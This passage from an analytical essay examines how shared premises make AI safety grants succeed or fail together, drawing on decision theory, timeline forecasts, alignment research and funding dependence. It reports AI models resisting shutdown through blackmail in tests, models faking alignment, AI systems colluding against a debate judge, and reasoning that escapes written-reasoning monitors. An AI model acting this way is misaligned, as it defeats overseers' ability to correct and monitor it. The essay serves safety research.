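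Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to repay it with a vast number of happy days. Even if an enormous number of people accepted the offer, the chance that anyone would get the reward would remain tiny, because every reward depends on the stranger having magical powers.

Correlation has the opposite effect if several successes are needed together. Suppose one grant pays for a test that detects dangerous behaviour in AI systems, another pays for a campaign to make the test compulsory, and neither is any use without the other. If each has an even chance of success and they are independent, both succeed with a probability of 25%. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 50%. For any correlation ρ between them:

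Chance that both succeed = ¼ + ¼ρ

Chance that at least one succeeds = ¾ − ¼ρ

Correlation raises the chance of two successes by exactly as much as it lowers the chance of at least one. Whether that is good or bad depends on how much a second success is worth after the first.

The same is true of larger portfolios. This table gives the final chance of catastrophe for the 1,000 grants under five assumptions about how successes reduce the original 20%:

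| Effect of successes | Separate premises | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes one percentage point | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Each removes 5% of the remaining risk | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| Each halves the remaining risk | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Any one removes all the risk | 0.13% | 10.0% |
| Ten or more remove all the risk, and fewer remove none | 19.4% | 14.6% |

A shared premise hurts if each further success removes less risk than the one before, and helps if each removes more. In the last row, a funder with separate premises can expect only five successes and will rarely reach ten, while a funder with a shared premise has about a 27% chance of doing so.

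The row that best fits AI safety depends on the grants. If each success makes only a small difference to the risk, the first two rows are reasonable approximations, and correlation hardly matters. The third and fourth rows are better models of safety techniques that engineers combine as layers of defence, each meant to catch what the others miss. Correlation could do a lot of harm there, depending on how strongly the layers tend to fail together. The last row better fits a programme in which research, regulation and adoption by companies must all succeed. A funder of such a programme has reason to choose grants that would work in the same circumstances, even though this makes it more likely that they will all fail together.

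### Decisions whose stakes swamp the rest

Defenders of the many-gambles argument have made exceptions for cases like this. The argument requires that no decision's stakes swamp the rest. Zhao illustrates this requirement with someone who makes the decisions of an ordinary life, but also has to choose between a gamble with equal chances of saving a million people or nobody and saving 400,000 for certain. The result of the whole series depends almost entirely on that one choice, so a person who would play safe in it may also prefer to play safe throughout. Zhao concedes that the argument does not oblige this person to maximize expected value, but considers such cases improbable.

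A funder who works on AI catastrophes normally faces outcomes that dominate the total good it does. A catastrophe that killed billions of people would affect that total far more than any grant to a school or a clinic. It would also wipe out the benefit of all 1,000 grants at once, so the grants can't offset each other's bad luck as separate gambles would. This can be hard to see because each grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 20,000 on average, which makes it look like a small gamble in a long series.

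The funder's other gambles may not make up for this. Wilkinson's theorems also cover a one-off choice followed by enough other gambles, but for any fixed number of other gambles, there are stakes high enough that a risk-averse agent will still play safe.

Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² must choose between an even chance of saving 100 people and a certainty of saving 40. The agent would normally take the 40, but will gamble if they also face 10,000 independent coin flips, each of which saves two people or nobody. If the numbers are 1,000 and 400, the agent takes the 400 even with the 10,000 flips, because doing so has an REU about 120 lives higher. With a million flips, they would gamble again. When the stakes are ten times larger, it takes a hundred times as many other gambles to have the same effect, because the spread of their total grows only with the square root of their number.

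Wilkinson's examples of rare decisions include Harry Truman's choice to use nuclear weapons against Japan and Katharine McCormick's choice to fund the contraceptive pill, one of Karnofsky's models for hits-based giving. McCormick's gift may well have been right, but if Wilkinson is correct, a risk-averse donor in her position couldn't have justified it by pointing to a lifetime of smaller gifts.

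Thoma has argued that a theory of risk aversion offers no real alternative to expected value if the two agree about small-stakes gambles. Wilkinson replies that the rare moral decisions with enormous stakes are the most important ones to get right. This reply is convincing for AI safety, which is entirely about such decisions, whether or not it succeeds as a defence of risk-averse theories in general.

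### Gambles that can end the series

Stefánsson adds that the many-gambles argument works only if an agent who loses one gamble can take the next and still enjoy whatever they win. A gamble that might cause human extinction does not meet this condition.

Stefánsson's planner now expects a series of the same gambles as before, each losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. The planner can also accept an even chance of gaining 2 units or going extinct, where extinction means only that no further gambles are possible. A planner with r(p) = p² who looks two gambles ahead may accept. Two of the ordinary gambles aren't worth taking, so this planner loses nothing by going extinct, and the offer has an REU of 0.5. A planner who looks a hundred gambles ahead has a future with an REU of about 42 units. Accepting would cut that to about 11, so this planner refuses.

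Taking a longer view thus makes the planner more willing to take ordinary gambles but less willing to risk extinction. A risk-neutral planner would also refuse the extinction gamble, because it carries a 50% chance of gaining 2 units and a 50% chance of losing a future worth 50 units on average.

For AI safety funders, this exception applies most directly to grants that could make a catastrophe more likely, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. A funder can't excuse that risk by saying that other grants will make up for the harm, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to benefit from their successes. Most failed grants only waste money, and the series continues. A grant that lowers the risk of catastrophe protects the rest of the series, so Stefánsson's condition is no reason to avoid it.

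### Can many small reductions count as one large one?

Several philosophers have asked how to judge many tiny reductions of one risk, mostly as part of asking whether people may ignore very small probabilities. Ignoring them would let people refuse Pascal's mugger. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000 who could save about two lives through a malaria charity or lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by an estimated 1 in 10 billion. If the donor may ignore a chance that small, the malaria charity is the better choice.

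Kosonen objects that this reasoning defeats itself when everyone follows it. In the asteroid case, the operators of each defence system would see that their own chance of making a difference was tiny and decide to save the cost of firing, so the asteroid would hit. Kosonen considers a remedy called "Collective Difference-Making", on which each person asks whether everyone's choices together have more than a negligible chance of making a difference. If they do, nobody may ignore their own small chance of making a difference.

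On this view, AI safety donations may together be much less of a long shot. Kosonen suggests that $1 billion could plausibly lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming that the risk over the next century is 0.1% and the money removes one hundredth of it. The same reduction would come from 100,000 donations of $10,000 if each lowered the chance by 1 in 10 billion. This calculation adds the reductions together, unlike the asteroid case, where one hit is enough. Correlation between the donations would therefore leave the total unchanged, although doubt about a premise they share should already have lowered the estimate for each one.

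The 1,000 grants show how much it can matter whether a funder evaluates grants separately or together. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen mentions that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon would have ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000. A funder who applied that threshold to each grant separately would reject them all, because each lowers the risk by only 1 in 20,000. Together they lower it by 1 in 20, which is above any reasonable threshold.

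The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) gives a similar answer for one person's choices over time. Someone who is repeatedly offered the same small chance of a huge benefit, and always turns it down as negligible, will almost certainly miss out. Pruss therefore suggests deciding which small probabilities to ignore at the level of whole policies instead of single choices.

It is less clear why a small donor should care about the collective probability. A commenter on *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an online summary of Kosonen's argument, points out that a donor who can't influence other people doesn't have the collective's options. Someone who judges choices by their effects on welfare should compare the options they have, and none of those has the collective's probability of making a difference.

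The possible answers Kosonen mentions include rule consequentialism, which Zhao also uses, and evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what others like them will choose. A donor who finds neither convincing has little reason to adopt the collective view. But the objection doesn't apply to a large funder who makes all 1,000 grants, because the whole portfolio is one of that funder's options.

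How far the reply succeeds also depends on the size of the collective reduction. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is still below Buffon's threshold, though just above the 1 in 144,768 that *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* attributes to his contemporary Condorcet. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the same figures, $1 billion for a chance of 1 in 100,000, to illustrate the worry that such spending is fanatical, meaning that it pursues tiny probabilities of enormous value. They consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view.

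Kosonen calls the estimate conservative because the median expert in the surveys put the chance of an AI catastrophe ever happening at 5%. If the same money removed one hundredth of a 5% risk, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000, which passes both thresholds.

If grants together reduce the risk enough, funders aren't chasing a negligible chance, but they still don't have the long series of gambles that the many-gambles argument needs. A portfolio that lowers the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points has a 95% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and the funder can't repeat the event to even out the luck. More grants could lower the risk further, but they would still be part of the same gamble.

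## Which premises do AI safety grants share?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who came to lead the team, recalls an early summary of those beliefs: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Individual grants also have their own premises, such as that a certain kind of research can work or that a company will use the results.

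A premise can set grants against each other as well as tie them together. Suppose a premise has probability q, and two conditionally independent grants have chances of success a and c if it is true, and b and d if it is false. The earlier covariance formula, for grants with equal chances, then becomes:

Covariance = q(1 − q)(a − b)(c − d)

This is positive if both grants do better when the premise is true, or both do better when it is false. It is negative if one does better when the premise is true and the other does better when it is false. It is zero if either grant is equally likely to succeed whether or not the premise is true.

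### How soon advanced AI arrives

In November 2026, several forecasts moved sharply earlier because of a study of internal data at the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and they attribute most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research.

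Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

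Outsiders can't check much of that assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the estimate unsurprising but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. If METR has misread the internal data, everyone who relied on its assessment has made the same mistake.

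Other evidence is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of software task that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. But in the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that turn benchmark scores directly into dates, but it is weaker evidence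 against METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, which also draws on training data, compute figures and interviews with staff.

Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that people should have broad timelines, meaning they should spread their probabilities over many possible years. Well-informed experts have long disagreed, and most are unsure themselves. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own median for AI with transformative effects was 2038. METR's later findings should make these dates earlier, but they don't remove the spread. Even Lifland and colleagues leave at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist before 2028.

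Grants that take years to pay off depend on the premise that transformative AI is still years away. Ord's examples include founding a research field, completing a PhD, training students and doing foundational research. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a five-year project would keep about 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

That discount is modest for a single project, but it applies to all slow projects at once. Suppose a funder backs a hundred of them, and each has a 10% chance of success if there is enough time and none if there isn't. With an 80% chance of enough time, the funder expects eight successes, and the hundred projects are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. If the deadline is instead the automation of white-collar work, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give implies at most a 50% chance of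 enough time. At 50%, the funder expects five successes, the same hundred projects are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and the chance that all of them fail rises from 20% to 50%.

Work on today's models is useful immediately, so it doesn't need long timelines, but it loses value if advanced AI is far off because later systems may be built differently. Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind current language models, did not exist nine years earlier. Work that suits the present leaders of companies and governments also loses value if advanced AI is far off. Protecting a company's models from theft depends less on timing because security is useful both now and later, although Lifland and colleagues think theft by China would matter a great deal if a superhuman AI researcher arrived soon.

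Training programmes also assume that human researchers will still be scarce when the trainees are ready. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in a language model, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their own progress. Together with METR's finding about judgement, this suggests that training people to run well-defined experiments is a riskier investment than training them to decide which experiments are worth running.

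Timelines are also partly within people's control. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A successful campaign to slow AI development would make every project that needs a long time more likely to succeed, because it would have more time to finish.

### How hard alignment is

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult this could be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic thought safety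 researchers could then do the most good by gathering evidence of the danger and raising the alarm.

Research that improves current training methods gets most of its value from the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, the improvements fail when they are needed most. In the optimistic one, they work, but developers would have avoided catastrophe without them. A grant can therefore produce a method that every company uses and still not affect whether a catastrophe happens.

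Evidence since 2023 counts against the optimistic scenario as Anthropic described it. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless mainly with examples of ordinary conversation, the standard approach at the time. When tested acting on their own in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

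They first tried the obvious remedy, training a model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. Training on examples in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on separate audits.

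Training on cases that closely resembled the tests also made the problem look solved in the tests when it wasn't. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results fit the intermediate scenario well, because the obvious method failed, a better one worked, and research was needed to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues add some encouraging evidence, since their agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change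 its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

None of this rules out the pessimistic scenario. The experiments concern models whose misbehaviour people can still recognise, whereas the pessimistic scenario is about systems that outmatch their overseers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A funder in late 2026 should therefore give real weight to both the intermediate and the pessimistic scenarios.

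Grants for better training methods, automated audits and supervising AI with other AI mostly depend on alignment being moderately hard, so they tend to fail together if alignment turns out to be hopeless. Campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI are most valuable in that case. Work against misuse, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists, matters even if alignment is easy. Research that measures how well alignment is going can be informative whether alignment is easy, moderately hard or hopeless, but it helps only if somebody uses the results.

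### Whether people can follow a model's reasoning

Many safety methods rely on the narrower premise that models will do their important thinking in writing. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it, or have other models read it, to catch bad intentions.

This premise has weakened. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason to work on "white-box" monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity directly.

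Grants to monitor written reasoning depend on the premise that models write out their reasoning. Grants for white-box monitoring become more valuable if that premise is false, because they offer another way to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A funder who backs both is better protected against a change in how models think than one who backs several ways of monitoring written reasoning.

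White-box research has its own shared premise, however. Ten grants towards a complete understanding of how neural networks work all depend on that understanding being achievable before it is too late. Anthropic's team mainly pursued this goal for years, but has now turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would be directly useful. Two leading teams have therefore moved most of their effort away from seeking a complete understanding, although this doesn't prove that it is impossible.

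### Whether developers and governments act

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a grant should lead to a safer outcome. For most technical grants, one step is that the companies building advanced AI adopt the results. This step was unusually easy for Kutasov and colleagues because they worked at Anthropic, whose models they wanted to improve. Anthropic has since used their methods in training. Researchers elsewhere must persuade a company to adopt their methods, even though this might slow the company down or make its product worse.

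Outside evaluators need a company's cooperation to begin. METR could estimate the pace of research at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access to internal data, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. If Anthropic stopped giving such access, every project that relied on its internal data would suffer, however good the researchers were.

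Policy grants need governments to act. Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. A funder could support research on how such an agreement would work, how countries could verify it and how to draft the laws it requires, but all three projects would have little effect if the United States or China refused to take part. Mowshowitz endorses a smaller proposal, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence behind METR's conclusions. That would need only one legislature to act, but several evaluation projects would still depend on the same vote.

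Suppose ten technical projects each have a 50% chance of producing a useful method. If each method needs approval from a different company, and each company has an independent 30% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one method comes into use is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If a single company decides on all ten together, with the same 30% chance of saying yes, that falls to just under 30%. Better research would hardly help in that case, because even if all ten projects were certain to succeed technically, the chance would rise only to 30%. Doubling the probability that the company says yes would double the chance that at least one method comes into use.

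In reality a company can accept some methods and reject others, so its decisions are less closely tied than this. But the reasons for rejecting one method often apply to others. For example, a company racing closely with competitors may reject any method that delays a release.

Some grants, such as those for whistleblower support and research on regulation, achieve more if the premise that developers will act voluntarily is false. Laws, for example, add less where companies would have taken the same precautions anyway. But many of these grants need a court or a government to act. A funder who moves money from technical research to regulation may just end up depending on a few legislatures instead of a few companies.

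### Where the money comes from

Grants with different scientific premises can still share a funder. Coefficient Giving has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and most of its money has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research through a single call for proposals that covered 21 research areas, so a cut to that budget could have affected all of them.

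The field has already lost a shared source of money. In 2022 the Future Fund, which relied on the fortunes behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed more than $100 million to projects on AI safety and other long-term problems. Their funding therefore depended on FTX, even though their research had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

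New funding for AI safety may depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, much of which is in the company's shares. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, calls a blockbuster offering. It is uncertain how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety, but even a small fraction could be large by the field's past standards. Until the donors sell their shares, a fall in the price reduces what they can give to every recipient.

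Such a fall might also come with slower AI progress, since investors value these companies partly for what they expect future models to do. Safety funding would then be plentiful when timelines are short and scarce when they are long, which would especially hurt slow projects.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a funder will have $100 million for new grants if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow, for an average of $70 million. If the funder spent everything on projects that can succeed only if progress is slow, an average of $20 million (½ × $40 million) would go to projects with time to succeed. That average would be $35 million if the budget were $70 million in both cases. For projects that can succeed only if progress is fast, the link between the budget and the speed of progress raises the average from $35 million to $50 million.

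The link isn't fixed. Share prices can also fall because of competition or higher interest rates, which may have no bearing on when advanced AI will arrive. A donor can weaken the link by selling shares early, and a funder can by paying for several years of a project in advance. Without such steps, a training programme that expects to renew its grant every year is betting both that its graduates will have time to matter and that AI share prices will stay high enough to fund the renewals.

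Shared funders can also lead to shared beliefs. Applicants have reason to propose work that fits a large funder's premises, and people move between the organisations involved. Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise but also make shared errors more likely.

### Which grants rise and fall together

The following table is the author's analysis. "True" means a grant does better if the premise is true, "false" means it does better if the premise is false, and "either" means the premise makes little difference. Difficulty is a matter of degree, so the difficulty column gives the level at which a grant is worth most.

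| Kind of grant | Advanced AI arrives soon | Difficulty of alignment | Written reasoning stays readable | Developers act voluntarily | Governments act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training new researchers | False | Moderate | Either | True | Either |
| Basic theory | False | Moderate to high | Either | True | Either |
| Better training methods for current models | True | Moderate | Either | True | Either |
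| Monitoring written reasoning | True | Moderate | True | True | Either |
| White-box monitoring | Either | Moderate | False | True | Either |
| Outside evaluation of models | Either | Any | True | True | True |
| Protecting models from theft | Either | Any | Either | True | True |
| Campaigning for a halt | Either | High | Either | False | True |

The entries are rough, and the details of a grant can change them. For instance, some outside evaluators need only the public version of a model. A campaign for a halt has mixed prospects if AI arrives soon, because the need is more urgent but there is less time to persuade anyone. The table has no column for funding because nearly every grant does better when its funder has more money.

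Two grants can offset each other on one premise and still share another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that written reasoning stays readable and an independent 30% chance that developers will adopt whatever monitoring works. If a funder backs two projects to monitor written reasoning, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 15%. Replacing one with a white-box project that works if written reasoning becomes unreadable raises that limit to 30%. Adding more monitoring techniques can't raise it further, because in the other 70% of cases developers adopt none of them.

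## How strong is the dependence between different lines of AI safety work?

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between the outcomes of AI safety grants. The closest evidence comes from a theoretical analysis of how safety techniques fail, surveys of experts, and experiments in which separate programmers or AI models made the same mistakes. This evidence suggests that similar lines of technical work depend on each other quite heavily, but it doesn't give a value for ρ.

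Published reviews of past grants look at them one at a time. Sempere (2021) used public information, and consulted few other people, to review projects backed by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI safety and other long-term risks (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*). The later *Review of past grants* points to a lack of reports on what such grants achieved. For example, a $100,000 grant in July 2022 supported a video game about the problem of building an AI that lets people switch it off, and almost two years later the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. Checks like these can establish whether a project delivered what it promised, but estimating a correlation would require testing whether projects that share a premise succeed or fail together more often than projects that don't.

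### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closest to asking this about research itself. They start from defence in depth, the idea of layering protections. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

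A little dependence is enough to remove most of the benefit of having several techniques. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all of them, and that they otherwise fail independently, with each one's overall chance of failure still 10%. The pairwise correlation is only 0.09, but the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, a hundred million times higher than under independence.

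Dung and Mai examine seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and a variant takes the ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will surpass its supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

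They then consider seven conditions, called failure modes, in which a technique might not provide safety:

- Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that the technique brings.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways ("emergent misalignment").
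- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

For each pairing, Dung and Mai reasoned from how the technique works and from published experiments where there were any. For example, they judged that collusion between AIs can't undermine human feedback, because only people give the ratings, but that it could undermine debate, because the two debaters might cooperate against the judge. In their matrix, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

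| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capabilities | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
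| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

That makes 27 vulnerable pairings out of 49, with three unclear. They are harsher in their written discussion, where they call extreme or sudden capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion. On those judgments, 20 of the 21 pairs of techniques share at least one failure mode. The exception is representation engineering with Scientist AI.

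Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the seven techniques they compare share many failure modes, though the overlap varies notably. The three that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) have almost the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that threatens both. Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, and Anthropic's difficulties with generalisation suggest that the danger is real.

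Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. It can't be converted into a correlation because they don't estimate how likely each condition is or how much it would raise a technique's chance of failing, and the covariance formula needs both. They also deliberately chose failure modes that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely, and they left out safety evaluations and the monitoring of finished systems. Still, the pattern is plausible. A funder who backs ten projects on human and AI feedback should expect them to be more dependent on one another than ten projects spread over the whole table.

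### Do experts' beliefs come in clusters?

If people who expect advanced AI soon also tend to think alignment is hard and catastrophe likely, a funder's staff may hold all three premises together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at a leading conference. Of these, 111 responded, rating their agreement with nine statements about AI.

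Field found two clusters of belief. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

The clusters may be loose, because Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The camps also overlap. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

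The survey also doesn't show whether forecasts of AI's arrival belong to either cluster. Its main timing question was about when people *should* build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, not when respondents expected it. Safety researchers, whose beliefs probably influence grants most, made up only 9% of respondents who gave their occupation.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap can't show how divided experts are in general.

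A larger panel run by the same institute could provide a better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Two later reports from the Forecasting Research Institute cover more of the panel's forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives dates for human-level AI, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the chances of an AI-caused catastrophe. Comparing each person's answers across the two sets of questions would show whether those who expect human-level AI sooner also give higher estimates of risk.

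Surveys measure how experts' beliefs differ, whereas ρ depends on how the grants' outcomes are related, so even a strong correlation between beliefs does not establish one between outcomes. If every expert gave a premise a 50% chance of being true, their answers would not vary and so could not correlate with their other beliefs, yet all the grants that needed the premise would still fail if it were false. Conversely, two beliefs may correlate only because the same people read the same authors, which would not make the grants' outcomes correlated.

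Clustered beliefs among evaluators affect which grants get funded. Suppose two premises are independent and each has an even chance of being true, but every evaluator believes either both or neither. Evaluators who believe both will fund some grants that need both to be true, and the rest will fund some that need both to be false. There is a 50% chance that exactly one premise is true, in which case none of these grants can succeed.

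### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

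Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification but could not discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time.

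If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Yet the programs' overall correlation, measured as their average covariance divided by their average variance, was only about 0.02. As in the example of the 1,000 grants, the failures were rare enough that their correlation was very low even though they had a strong tendency to happen together.

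About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes while common ones survive. Both could also be true of safety research. Reviewers of a paper or a grant proposal are good at catching errors they wouldn't make themselves, so the errors they miss may mostly be ones the whole field makes.

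The experiment used short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized it so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that calculations based on independence could overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless. AI safety projects also differ from each other far more than 27 attempts at one specification, which should make them less dependent, but nobody can measure their dependence by running them through a million tests, as the experiment did with the programs.

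### When AI does the research

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, now that AI can write programs cheaply. AI also does a growing share of safety research. For example, Chen and colleagues gave automated researchers ten known faults to work on. Projects with different aims and staff may therefore share the mistakes of the few models they all use.

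*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors may therefore become more correlated as researchers switch to better models.

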